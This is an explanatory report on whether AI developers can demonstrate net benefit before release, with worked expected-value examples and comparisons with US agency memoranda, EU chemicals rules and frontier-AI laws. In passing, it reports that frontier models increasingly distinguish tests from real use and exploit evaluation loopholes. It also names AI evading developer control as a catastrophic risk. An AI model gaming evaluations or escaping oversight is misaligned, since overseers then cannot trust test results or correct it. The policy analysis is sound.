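# Can a developer demonstrate that an AI system produces net benefit before deployment?

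## What a net-benefit case has to show

A net-benefit requirement obliges an AI developer to show, before releasing a system, that the system's expected benefits to the world exceed its expected costs. A net-benefit case is the developer's documented attempt to show this. Governments have long applied a similar test to their own decisions. Robinson notes in *Guidance Is Not Enough* that US federal agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations since 1993. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has committed to explain whether benefits to the world justify the risks it identifies. This commitment is part of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk.

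### Expected value and net benefit

Nobody knows in advance what a release will do, so the benefits and costs in such a case are expected values. The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), the manual its officials use to judge spending and regulation, describes the standard method. The analyst lists the possible values of each cost or benefit, multiplies each value by its probability, and adds up the results. Suppose a city is considering a program to schedule its buses, with a 70% chance of saving 100,000 dollars, a 20% chance of changing nothing, and a 10% chance of failing and costing 200,000 dollars. The expected value is 70,000 + 0 − 20,000, or 50,000 dollars. This figure is an average weighted by probability, and none of the three possible outcomes would save exactly that amount.

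Net benefit is the sum of the expected benefits minus the sum of the expected costs:

net benefit = (p₁b₁ + p₂b₂ + …) − (q₁c₁ + q₂c₂ + …)

Each b is a possible gain with probability p, and each c is a possible loss with probability q. All four are differences from a baseline, the world without the release. If a loss could happen anyway, q is only the probability that the release adds.

A hypothetical model has 50 million users, who each gain 200 dollars a year from it, or 10 billion dollars in all. Even without the model, a catastrophe that would cost 10 trillion dollars has a 0.1% chance of happening each year. That expected loss of 10 billion dollars a year is part of the baseline, so it does not count against the model. If the release raises the probability to 0.15%, the expected loss grows by 5 billion dollars a year, and the net benefit is 5 billion. An increase of 0.1 percentage points,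 to 0.2%, is the model's break-even probability, because the added expected loss then equals the users' gain.

Choosing the option with the highest expected value is a widely accepted but contested rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes its general form, expected utility theory, as the prevailing account of how to choose means to one's ends. The entry lists imprecise probabilities and risk aversion among the main challenges to the theory. Both are relevant to a catastrophe whose probability is largely a guess.

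### Five choices behind the sum

The definition does not specify whose welfare counts, what the baseline is, how far ahead to look, how strong the proof must be or who has to supply it. Two analysts who agree on every fact about a model can reach opposite conclusions if they answer these questions differently.

Whether a model shows a net benefit can depend on whose welfare counts. The UK government normally counts only effects on UK residents in its appraisals, with an exception for foreign aid, while Anthropic's policy refers to benefits to the world. Suppose the hypothetical model raised the yearly probability of catastrophe by 0.15 percentage points. The worldwide expected loss would be 15 billion dollars against a gain of 10 billion, so release would fail the test. But if all of the users lived in one country, and that country would suffer only a tenth of the catastrophe's harm, a government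 counting only its residents would estimate a loss of 1.5 billion and a net benefit of 8.5 billion.

The baseline is harder to set. British appraisals use "business as usual", meaning what would happen if current arrangements continued. For a new AI system, that world already contains other AI systems, and more are coming. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes four baselines for a new model's risk: human performance on the same task, the world at an earlier date such as 2023, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) raises a problem with counting competitors. If each company allows for the risks it expects from its rivals' future systems, each may act recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

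A baseline that moves with the market also hides accumulated risk. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that every model could look incrementally safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. Suppose, using the numbers above, that ten models in a row each add 0.01 percentage points to the yearly probability of catastrophe, and that each developer takes the world just before its own release as the baseline. Each developer reports a small addition, but together the ten models have doubled the probability.

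A developer has to use the same baseline for benefits and harms. Measuring the benefits against a world with no AI, and the harms against one in which rivals have already released something similar, overstates the net benefit. If a rival's product would give each of the 50 million users 180 of the 200 dollars in benefit anyway, the new model contributes only 20 dollars each, or 1 billion dollars in total, and the break-even probability falls from 0.1 to 0.01 percentage points. Some harms have no earlier level to subtract. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from the risk that exists without language models, but makes an exception for loss of control, where an AI system escapes the direction of the people running it, because all of that risk is new.

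The assessment period matters because benefits and harms may last for different lengths of time. British officials assess regulations over ten years and infrastructure over sixty, and agree a suitable period with the Treasury for matters such as nuclear waste. Suppose the developer publishes the model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to run it. Users may gain 20 billion dollars over two years and then move to something better, while copies of the weights add risk for ten years. Without discounting later years, the break-even probability is then 0.02 percentage points a year, a fifth of the earlier figure. A comparison with existing tools on the day of release cannot show how benefits and risks will change later, a limitation that the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) acknowledges.

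The standard of proof is the degree of confidence that a reviewer demands in the estimate of net benefit. It is separate from the probability of catastrophe, which is already part of that estimate. Suppose the developer's best estimate of the added risk is 0.05 percentage points, but anything from 0.01 to 0.3 is plausible. The best estimate gives a net benefit of 5 billion dollars, but the top of the range gives a net loss of 20 billion. A reviewer who asks only for a favourable best estimate will approve the release, while one who wants a net benefit across the whole range will not. The UK government asks its officials to report such ranges and to calculate "switching values", the points at which a changed assumption would reverse the conclusion. It also has them raise their cost estimates and lower their benefit estimates, because appraisals tend to be over-optimistic. There is little reason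 to expect a company to be less optimistic about its own product.

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. In ordinary regulation, an agency has to justify a new rule, and the product stays on sale until it does. A net-benefit requirement reverses this and places the burden on the developer. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) defends such a reversal with reasoning from Judge Weeramantry's 1995 dissent at the International Court of Justice, when New Zealand sought to continue its case over French nuclear tests. He argued that the party creating a threat of irreversible damage may hold most of the information about it. This argument applies better to risks than to benefits, because a developer knows more than outsiders about its model's dangerous abilities but has no such advantage in knowing how much a teacher or a small firm will gain.

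Few governments require even a risk assessment, which is narrower than showing net benefit. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that only four of the twenty have binding rules on assessing systemic risks, and that fewer than a third of the provisions on the subject apply to models before release.

### Safe, no worse than the rest, or worth it

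Developers already make two kinds of claim that sound like a claim of net benefit. One is that a system's risk is acceptably low. Developers usually make this claim in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that applies to a stated setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the safety case's formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into four parts: an argument, the evidence for it, the objective that the system be safe enough, and the scope within which the argument holds.

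None of the four involves benefits, so a system that is of no use to anyone can have an excellent safety case. *Affirmative safety* (2024) would place the burden of proof on AI developers, as nuclear regulators place it on reactor designers, but developers would have to prove only that certain risks stay below limits set by a regulator. A net-benefit case needs much of the same evidence about risks, plus evidence about what people gain. It can also succeed where a safety case fails, since a large enough benefit outweighs a considerable risk. People who favour a fixed risk threshold, above which no benefit can justify release, object to this trade-off.

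The other claim is that a system adds little to the existing risk. This added risk is called marginal risk, while the total is called absolute risk. Williams and colleagues consider marginal risk easier to measure, because catastrophes are too rare to supply data on absolute probabilities. However, they are wary of using competitors as the baseline. They doubt that an aviation company could persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

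The hypothetical model shows that some of the claims can be true while others are false. The table keeps the model's 50 million users and existing 0.1% yearly probability of catastrophe, and varies the other values. "Adds little" here means adding no more than a hundredth of the existing risk.

| Threshold for total yearly risk | Risk the model adds (percentage points) | Yearly gain per user | Total risk below threshold? | Adds little? | Benefits exceed costs? |
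|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.001 | $200 | No (0.101%) | Yes | Yes (by $9.9 billion) |
| 0.2% | 0.001 | $1 | Yes (0.101%) | Yes | No (short by $50 million) |
| 0.2% | 0.05 | $200 | Yes (0.15%) | No | Yes (by $5 billion) |

Each claim is false in one row where the other two are true, so establishing one does not establish another. The top row is close to a situation that Anthropic foresees in its policy. The company promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if its own contribution to the total is limited, and it considers separately whether the benefits justify the risk. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out, the company can therefore signal that it finds the industry's overall risk unacceptably high and still decide to proceed.

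### The difficulty of proving it beforehand

The UK government distinguishes appraisal, which comes before a decision, from evaluation, which comes afterwards and can examine the results. A net-benefit case made before deployment is an appraisal. For the hypothetical model, it requires forecasts of the number of users, the gain to each user and the added probability of catastrophe.

Unlike someone forecasting the benefits of a bridge or a bus timetable, the developer of a general-purpose model may not know what it will be used for. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that other firms adapt these models and build them into products across many sectors, so the downstream effects are unclear when the developer has to define the scope of its assessment. Even for a system that replaces one known process, *MARIA* (Chen, Ma et al., 2025) observes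 that the true outcomes needed for a comparison often become available late or remain unknowable.

A wrong forecast of the number of users can make an estimate of net benefit wrong. According to Williams and colleagues, accidents such as bad health advice are likely to grow with the number of users, as do the benefits, so the errors partly cancel out. The risk of a catastrophe that needs only one capable and malicious user does not scale in this way. Williams and colleagues also found that at least six AI companies took competitors' models into account in their safety policies as of October 2025, so a weakly protected release could lead other companies to loosen their own safeguards. Any resulting harm would count against the release, but no laboratory test of the model would reveal it.

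Even tests of the model itself have limits. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Feakins and colleagues object to treating a finished system as safe because its developer found nothing wrong with it. They argue that confidence in aircraft comes from engineering decisions throughout development, and that test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence.

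The developer can get some evidence by studying people who use earlier models and by running a pilot. This evidence is more useful for estimating benefits than for estimating the risk of catastrophe. Data from a few thousand users can show how much time a tool saves in a month, but a month without a catastrophe provides almost no evidence about an event with a yearly probability of 0.1%.

### Three methods and one imbalance

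Existing practice offers three partial models for a net-benefit case. Government agencies use regulatory impact analysis to list, price and compare the costs and benefits of a proposed rule. Uplift studies measure what people can do with an AI system that they could not do with other available tools, usually to estimate the risk of misuse. Medical-device approval requires a manufacturer to support a claim of benefit for a particular use and to weigh that benefit against the risks.

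All three must account for AI benefits and costs that take very different forms. The benefits are mostly small for each person, spread over very many people and hard to trace to one system. A user who is 200 dollars better off at the end of the year may not know it, or the gain may have come from a rival product. The cost that worries people most is a tail cost, a very large loss with a very small probability. If a release doubled the yearly probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.2%, the average wait for one would shorten from 1,000 years to 500, and a few years of records could not reveal the change. Yet in the cost-benefit calculation, that change would cancel out everything the 50 million users gain. Ziosi and colleagues regard cost-benefit analysis as poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty, partly because it is hard to apply to harms that nobody can quantify,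 and they list choosing a better method as one of the field's open problems.

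## Rules that already ask for proof of net benefit

From March 2024 to April 2025, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), a memorandum known as M-24-10, imposed something close to a net-benefit requirement on US federal agencies. Young issued it as director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run. It covered the AI that agencies used themselves, so a company releasing a model to the public had no such duty.

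### A balancing test and its removal

M-24-10 set minimum practices for "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that could significantly affect people's safety, civil rights or access to important services. *OMB Releases Final Guidance Memo on the Government’s Use of AI* (Crowell & Moring, 2024) includes traffic control, medical devices and tenant screening among its examples.

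Before using such a system, an agency had to write an impact assessment that stated the expected benefit. Young preferred benefits that the agency could measure after deployment, such as lower costs or shorter waits. If the agency could not feasibly measure the benefit, it was supposed to show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives.

Under the paragraph on risks, agencies "should not use the AI" if its benefits "do not meaningfully outweigh the risks". "Should" makes this weaker than the memorandum's many "must" clauses, although "meaningfully" sets a higher standard than a bare surplus of benefits. A later paragraph, which uses "must", required an office not directly involved in developing the system to check that the expected benefits outweighed the potential risks. An agency therefore had to confirm some surplus and was advised to look for a clear one. Young gave no method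 for comparing benefits and risks of different kinds, such as a shorter wait and a wrongly refused claim.

Agencies had until December 2024 to comply. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) replaced the memorandum in April 2025, so the test was fully in effect for about four months.

The replacement, M-25-21, merges the two categories into "high-impact" AI and keeps the impact assessment. An agency must record the expected benefit, "supported by specific metrics or qualitative analysis", and compare it with existing processes. It must also summarise direct costs and expected savings, and describe possible effects on privacy and civil rights. An agency reviewer who has not worked on the system looks for concerns or gaps. An official then signs to accept the risk.

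M-25-21 does not include the balancing test from M-24-10. An agency must collect much of the material for a net-benefit case, but none of the minimum practices requires anyone to weigh the benefits against the risks. Suppose a welfare office has a tool that saves $2 million a year in staff time but wrongly rejects claims worth $3 million to the claimants. Under M-24-10, the office should not have used the tool, but under M-25-21 it can record both figures, describe its safeguards and appeals process, and have an official accept the remaining risk.

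An agency must still stop using a high-impact system if it cannot properly mitigate the risks or has not carried out the minimum practices. Small pilots are exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice that would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations.

### How agencies complied

The deadline for the new practices was 3 April 2026. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts more than 3,600 uses of AI in the agencies' inventories for 2025, of which 445 were high-impact. More than 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed lacked some required information about risk. Agencies filled in these inventories themselves before the deadline, so the figure shows how much work agencies still had to do rather than how many broke the rule.

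After the deadline, FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Labor said it had complied. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, neither replied nor posted an updated inventory. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had reported 215 of the 445 high-impact uses, according to Government Executive (2026). It filled in every compliance field for the 90 it had deployed.

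The agency that wants to use a system also classifies it, so it can also avoid the practices by deciding that the use is not high-impact. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found 32 that agencies had downgraded, nine of them law-enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. In over half of the 32 cases, the agency said the AI's output was not "the principal basis" for a decision. FedScoop found further changes around the deadline. For example, the Department of Energy reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools at one of its laboratories. Some of these changes may be right, since an assistant that drafts emails has little influence on decisions.

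This can leave out general-purpose tools that staff use for clinical work, as happened at the VA. The department treated a tool that listens to medical visits and drafts notes as high-impact and applied the safeguards, but it did not do the same for two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, although staff were using them for similar work. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) examined 135 prompts that staff had shared and classed 79 as clinical, mostly for writing notes. VA leaders compared the tools to search engines, but the inspectors rejected the comparison because a chat tool produces new text, which may end up in a patient's record.

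The department could not have weighed the benefits of these tools against their risks, because it could not measure how widely staff used them in clinical care, which any estimate of benefit requires. The inspectors searched a safety-reporting system that receives about 180,000 submissions a year and found no mention of AI. This is weak evidence of safety, because the system had no category for AI and the department could not identify records written with it. The VA has since agreed to produce guidance by April 2027 that includes performance assessments before deployment.

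*Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026), by the Department of Agriculture's Office of Inspector General, found a more basic failure. Inspectors picked eight AI uses whose descriptions suggested a high impact, and the department had not performed or documented the required reviews for them. The inspectors said this happened because the department had put adopting AI ahead of governing it. On the benefit side, auditors at the GAO, which examines federal programs for Congress, found that the tax service had no process for ensuring that its AI spending served agency-wide goals.

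All of this shows whether agencies did the assessments, but little about their quality. M-25-21 requires agencies to publish inventories and summaries of waivers, but its minimum practices do not include publishing the impact assessments. Outsiders can see that an agency reports having assessed a benefit, but cannot judge the estimate.

### When a company has to prove it

The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, places the burden of proof on the company. The EU lists certain substances of very high concern, such as those that cause cancer, and sets a date after which nobody may use them without authorisation. A company that wants to keep using one must apply for each use and submit a report on exposure and an analysis of the alternatives. Two committees at the European Chemicals Agency give opinions, one on the risk and the other on the socio-economic case. The European Commission decides after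 the member states vote.

*Article 60*, as reproduced on reachonline.eu, provides two routes to authorisation. If the applicant shows that it adequately controls the risk, the Commission must grant the authorisation regardless of the benefits. This route resembles a safety case. When the applicant cannot show adequate control, or the substance has no known safe level of exposure, the Commission may grant an authorisation only if the socio-economic benefits outweigh the risk to health or the environment and there is no suitable alternative. Every authorisation has a review date, and the holder must keep exposure as low as is technically and practically possible.

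The condition about alternatives prevents an applicant from choosing a baseline that makes its product look better. Suppose a coating is worth 10 million euros a year to its users and causes 4 million euros of harm. Compared with having no coating, it has a net benefit of 6 million. But if a harmless substitute would provide 8 million euros of the same benefit, the original coating adds only 2 million in benefit and causes 4 million in harm.

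An approval can be annulled when the evidence for it is thin, as happened with chromium trioxide, a carcinogen used in metal plating. In 2015, the German company Lanxess Deutschland applied to continue six uses of the chemical. The European Commission approved them with some restrictions in 2020, although the European Parliament had objected. Parliament sued, and in April 2023 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the approval for plating and for surface treatments in aerospace and other industries.

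According to the case summary in the University of Copenhagen's *MRF 2023.94* (2023), the Court accepted that every scientific assessment involves uncertainty, but objected that the Commission had not adequately checked whether the company's information met the legal requirements. The risk assessment was too weak to support a comparison with the benefits, and the information on alternatives was deficient. The Court found that there was too little evidence to conclude that the benefits outweighed the risks, without finding that the risks were greater.

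The European Commission's *European Court of Justice Judgment in Case C-144/21 (European Parliament vs. Commission)* (2025) has since set out what applicants must provide. Exposure data must be representative of every site in the application. Applicants must justify both the function they need from the substance and the level of performance. They must also describe the use precisely, and the Commission gives "various items" as an example of a description that is too broad. The Commission found 12 pending applications deficient, mostly because the applicants had not justified the function and performance they claimed to need.

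The developer of a general-purpose AI model would struggle to meet that standard. "Helping 50 million people with their work" is about as broad as "various items", and the alternatives differ by task. A programmer may have three rival models available, while a patient who speaks a rare language may have none. The developer could group similar uses, as the Commission allows chemical companies to do, but it would first need to know what those uses are.

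The Court kept the annulled approval in effect for a year because immediate annulment would have removed the safety conditions attached to it. The year passed without a new decision, so as of May 2025, REACH's transitional rules let companies covered by the original, weak application keep using the substance while they waited, without being bound by those conditions. Whether a burden of proof protects people therefore depends on what applicants may do before they meet it.

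People disagree about how demanding the test is in practice. ClientEarth's *EU court closes door to unjustified use of dangerous chemicals* (2021) reports that the Commission had rejected almost none of nearly 200 applications, even where the evidence had significant problems. ClientEarth campaigns and litigates against such approvals, but a court judgment archived by BAILII, a free database of case law, also describes a case in which the socio-economic committee supported an authorisation in 2014 despite deficiencies in the applicants' analysis of benefits.

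The test may have an effect even if few applications are rejected, since companies may replace a substance rather than try to defend it. ClientEarth itself cites a finding by the chemicals agency that the need for authorisation has encouraged substitution. An AI developer facing a similar rule might drop its riskiest features before applying, and the rejection rate would not reflect that change.

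### Frontier-AI laws ask about risk

The main rules for the most capable AI models do not require evidence of benefit. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its fullest duties to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk, follow it, and publish summaries of their assessments when they release a new model. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, including a model helping someone make biological weapons or evading its developer's control.

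New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. Crowell & Moring reports that the state's attorney general announced a unit in November 2026 to lead its enforcement. The version that legislators first passed in 2025 would also have banned releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban. American courts often consider an activity's usefulness when deciding whether its risk is unreasonable, so a model's benefits might have counted under that ban.

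The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a way to show they comply with the AI Act. A company that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to set criteria for acceptable risk before release and to proceed only if the model meets them. It must justify the decision to proceed in a report to the AI Office, but the justification concerns risk and safety margins rather than net benefit.

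| Rule | What has to be shown, and by whom | Who receives it | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-24-10 (replaced in 2025) | Agency: benefits outweigh risks | Reviewer inside the agency | Agency should not use the system |
| M-25-21 | Agency: expected benefit, costs, impacts and safeguards | Agency official who accepts the risk | Agency must stop using the system if it has not carried out the practices |
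| REACH, where control of the risk is not shown | Company: benefits outweigh risks, and no suitable alternative exists | European Commission | No authorisation, though earlier users may continue until a decision |
| SB 53 | Large developer: how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk | The public | Penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Large developer: much the same as SB 53 | The public and a state office | Penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |
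| EU code of practice | Signatory: the model's systemic risks are acceptable | EU AI Office | Signatory does not release the model |

Elsewhere in the AI Act, the Commission must consider the size and likelihood of benefits to individuals and society when deciding whether to add a use of AI to the list of high-risk uses. This affects which systems the EU regulates strictly, but it does not require developers to prove a benefit before release.

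Under SB 53, the state can penalise a large developer for breaking its own published framework, so a developer that wrote a benefit test into its framework would be bound by it. No frontier law requires Anthropic's competitors to match its voluntary promise on benefits.

### Arguments over adding benefits

Supporters of a benefit test can point out that a rule about risk alone, such as one requiring a safety case, lets a useless model pass. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, made a related argument about government AI, telling FedScoop that without the required practices, agencies have no way to validate that their riskiest tools work, which leads to failed projects, wasted money and harm. A benefit test also raises the question of whether a developer could provide most of the same value with a less capable model, or by giving only vetted users access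 to a dangerous feature.

One argument against requiring proof of net benefit is that it causes delay. Vought's memorandum directs agencies to remove "bureaucratic bottlenecks", and a VA official told the inspectors that the guidance was to minimise unnecessary oversight. Experience with REACH gives this concern some support, as the Commission acknowledges considerable delays because applications far exceed its capacity. Delay is a greater problem for AI than for metal plating, since a model may be out of date before a committee has finished reviewing it. Another difficulty, suggested by the shortage of refusals under REACH, is that a regulator may be unable to correct a company's optimism about its own product.

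Whether benefits would excuse dangerous releases depends on how legislators write the test. Under REACH, benefits can excuse a risk, since they matter only when an applicant has not shown that it controls the risk. M-24-10 made benefits an additional requirement. It required agencies to stop using a system whose risks exceeded an acceptable level and could not be sufficiently reduced, however large the benefits, and also told them not to use a system whose benefits were too small.

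Suppose the law sets a risk threshold of 0.2% a year, and releasing the hypothetical model would raise the probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.25%. If each of its 50 million users gained $400, the total benefit of $20 billion would exceed the added expected loss of $15 billion. A rule based on REACH could permit the release if there were no suitable alternative. A rule based on M-24-10 would forbid it, and would also reject a model that kept the risk below the threshold but benefited its users too little.

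## Costing a release the way agencies cost a regulation

In M-24-10, Young gave agencies no method for comparing an AI system's benefits with its risks, but they have one for regulations in Circular A-4, OMB's guidance on regulatory impact analysis. *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a government list of frequently asked questions, gives an expected economic effect of $100 million or more a year as one trigger for the full procedure. If releasing the hypothetical model were a federal regulation, its yearly benefits of $10 billion would be 100 times that threshold.

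The version of the circular in force dates from 2003. OMB replaced it with a revision in November 2023. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025) describes the revision's main features, including a 2% discount rate, a worldwide view of costs and benefits in some cases, and the option of giving extra weight to effects on poorer people. The White House's executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (31 January 2025) directed OMB to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 text, and OMB did so in February.

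The revision had critics well before that. In *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis*, Dudley (2025), who once ran the OMB office that reviews regulations, repeats her earlier complaint that parts of the draft seemed "designed to steer analytical results" towards the administration's preferences. *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* reports that the nine peer reviewers mostly thought the changes on discounting, distribution and geographical scope were ill-advised.

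The choice of version could decide whether a model passes. Under the 2003 version, analysts describe who gains and who loses but do not weight the dollars. With the weights suggested in 2023, a dollar gained by someone on twice the median income counts as about 38 cents. If all 50 million users of the hypothetical model were that well off, their $10 billion gain would count as $3.8 billion. The break-even probability would fall from 0.1 to 0.038 percentage points a year, assuming the catastrophe's costs kept their full weight.

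### Baseline and alternatives

An agency must begin a regulatory analysis by identifying the problem it wants the rule to solve, such as a failure of private markets. A company launching a product has no such duty and can answer that people want it. That answer is reasonable for users, but people who never use the model also bear the risk of a catastrophe, and the price does not include their losses.

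The next step is to set the baseline. Robinson wants agencies to separate the effects of their own decisions from the effects of decisions by others, such as Congress. For a model release, the others are mainly rival developers. Suppose a rival will launch an equally useful and equally risky model in six months. The developer's release then brings forward half a year of benefits and half a year of added risk. The break-even probability stays at 0.1 percentage points a year because the benefits and the period of added risk have both halved. Now suppose instead that the rival's model would add no risk, but users who had already adopted the first model would stay with it for two years. The release would still contribute only $5 billion in benefits but would add two years of risk, so the break-even probability would drop to 0.025 points a year.

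The 2003 circular also has agencies compare their preferred option with at least one stricter and one looser alternative. Under the executive order behind the circular, they should choose the approach with the largest net benefit, unless a law requires something else. Meeting this standard is harder than showing that benefits exceed costs. The table below compares three ways of releasing the hypothetical model over two years. Full release now would add 0.05 percentage points to the yearly probability of catastrophe. Six months of further safety work would cut this to 0.02 points. Limiting the riskiest features to vetted users would cut it to 0.01 points but give up a tenth of the benefits.

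| Option | Users' gain | Added expected loss | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release now | $20 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Full release after six months | $15 billion | $3 billion | $12 billion |
| Restricted release now | $18 billion | $2 billion | $16 billion |

All three options pass a simple net-benefit test, but full release now is the worst of them. Going from restricted to full release brings users another $2 billion and adds $8 billion to the expected loss. A developer would miss this by comparing full release only with no release.

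### Listing and pricing the effects

Robinson recommends starting with a diagram that links a rule's requirements to all its possible impacts, because analysts are often tempted to "just dive in". A diagram for a general-purpose model would have to include people who don't use it, such as the patients of a doctor who does, workers who compete with it and victims of fraud committed with its help.

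Some apparent benefits on such a list are transfers, which move money from one person to another without making society richer. If a firm uses the model instead of paying an illustrator $1,000, the firm saves $1,000 and the illustrator loses the same amount. The gain to society is the value of whatever the illustrator does with the freed time, minus the cost of running the model and any drop in quality. A developer that added up its customers' savings would count the whole $1,000 as a benefit.

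Whether an analyst counts a harm as a cost or subtracts it from the benefits does not change the net benefit, but it can change the ratio of benefits to costs. Suppose a model saves its users $12 billion of time, makes errors that cost them $2 billion, and costs $1 billion to run. The net benefit is $9 billion, but benefits are four times costs if the analyst counts the errors as a cost and ten times costs if the analyst subtracts them from the benefits. OMB's 2023 revision warned agencies against relying on such ratios, and the same caution applies to a developer's claim that its model returns ten dollars for every dollar of harm.

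For pricing, economists usually ask what people would pay to obtain a benefit or avoid a harm. With time or software this is fairly straightforward, though measuring what AI users actually gain is a large subject of its own. For deaths, agencies use the value of a statistical life, which is a price for small changes in the risk of dying. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently puts it at $14.2 million, for analyses in 2025 dollars. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $142 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. On average, one fewer of them would die, and together they would have paid $14.2 million:

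value of a statistical life = payment per person ÷ reduction in risk = $142 ÷ (1/100,000) = $14.2 million

Suppose the hypothetical model gives health advice that lowers each user's yearly risk of death by one in a million. With 50 million users, that is 50 fewer deaths, worth $710 million, or $14.20 per user. If bad advice from the same model causes 20 deaths, the cost is $284 million. The two figures are comparable only because the analyst used the same value, $14.2 million per death, for both.

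At that price, the running example's $10 trillion catastrophe is equivalent to about 700,000 deaths with no damage to property. The department's figure has risen with prices and real incomes since 2012, when it was $9.1 million. At that earlier value, the same deaths would come to $6.4 trillion. The figure measures what people pay to avoid small risks to themselves, so it is a less certain guide to an event that kills much of a population at once.

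### Discounting

A dollar today is worth more than a dollar in ten years, partly because its owner can invest it in the meantime. To compare the two, analysts convert future amounts into present values:

present value = future amount ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

Here r is the yearly discount rate and t is the number of years. Under the 2003 circular, agencies report their results at both 3%, which approximates how consumers trade present against future spending, and 7%, an estimate of the average return on private investment. The choice of rate matters little over short periods. The GAO reports that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens US air passengers, projected that its body scanners would cost $707 million from 2015 to 2017. Discounted, this came to $666 million at 3% and $618 million at 7%.

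The choice of discount rate matters a great deal over thirty years. A $10 trillion catastrophe thirty years from now has a present value of $4.1 trillion at 3% and $1.3 trillion at 7%. Suppose a release brings $10 billion in benefits today and adds a one-off risk of that catastrophe. Without discounting, the release breaks even if the added risk is 0.1 percentage points. The break-even risk rises to 0.24 points at 3% and 0.76 points at 7%. The same arithmetic applies to deaths, so at 7% a death in thirty years counts for about an eighth as much as a death today. Many people find this hard to accept, and the 2003 circular lets agencies add a calculation with a lower rate when a rule affects future generations.

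Discounting has no effect on the break-even probability when benefits and added risk occur in the same years, because it shrinks both equally. Even when the timing differs, the effect can be modest. In the earlier example of published weights, users gained $20 billion over two years while copies of the weights added risk for ten. The break-even probability was 0.02 points a year without discounting, and it rises only to 0.022 at 3% and 0.026 at 7%. A developer could use the discount rate to make a release look much better only if the harms came decades after the benefits.

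### Break-even analysis

Under the 2003 circular, agencies formally analyse uncertainty for rules with effects above $1 billion a year. They assign probabilities to a range of values for each important input and report the resulting range of net benefits. This can work for the number of users or the time each user saves, because earlier products provide some data. When nobody can defend a probability, agencies often use break-even analysis. They calculate how likely the unknown event would have to be for benefits to equal costs, and ask whether the actual probability is likely to be higher or lower.

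TSA's *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (2016), the rule that allows body scanners at US airport checkpoints, is an example. The main benefit of a scanner is that it may stop someone from carrying a bomb onto an aircraft, but TSA did not know how often that would happen without scanners. Its analysts instead calculated how often the scanners would have to prevent an attack to cover their cost.

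The scanners' projected cost for 2015 to 2017 averages about $236 million a year. Suppose a successful bombing would kill 200 people. At the $9.9 million that the Department of Transportation used for a statistical life in 2016, the loss would be $1.98 billion, and the scanners would have to prevent one such attack about every eight years to break even. The GAO notes that TSA's break-even analysis left out indirect costs and damage to the wider economy, and the result depends heavily on whether these are counted. If they raised the loss to $20 billion, preventing one attack every 85 years would be enough.

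For a model release, the unknown is the probability of catastrophe that the release adds each year. The hypothetical model's break-even probability comes from dividing the yearly benefit by the loss:

break-even probability = yearly benefit ÷ loss = $10 billion ÷ $10 trillion = 0.001

or 0.1 percentage points a year. The next table shows how the result changes when the benefit or the loss is ten times larger or smaller. Each entry is in percentage points a year.

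| Yearly benefit | Loss of $1 trillion | Loss of $10 trillion | Loss of $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| $10 billion | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| $100 billion | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |

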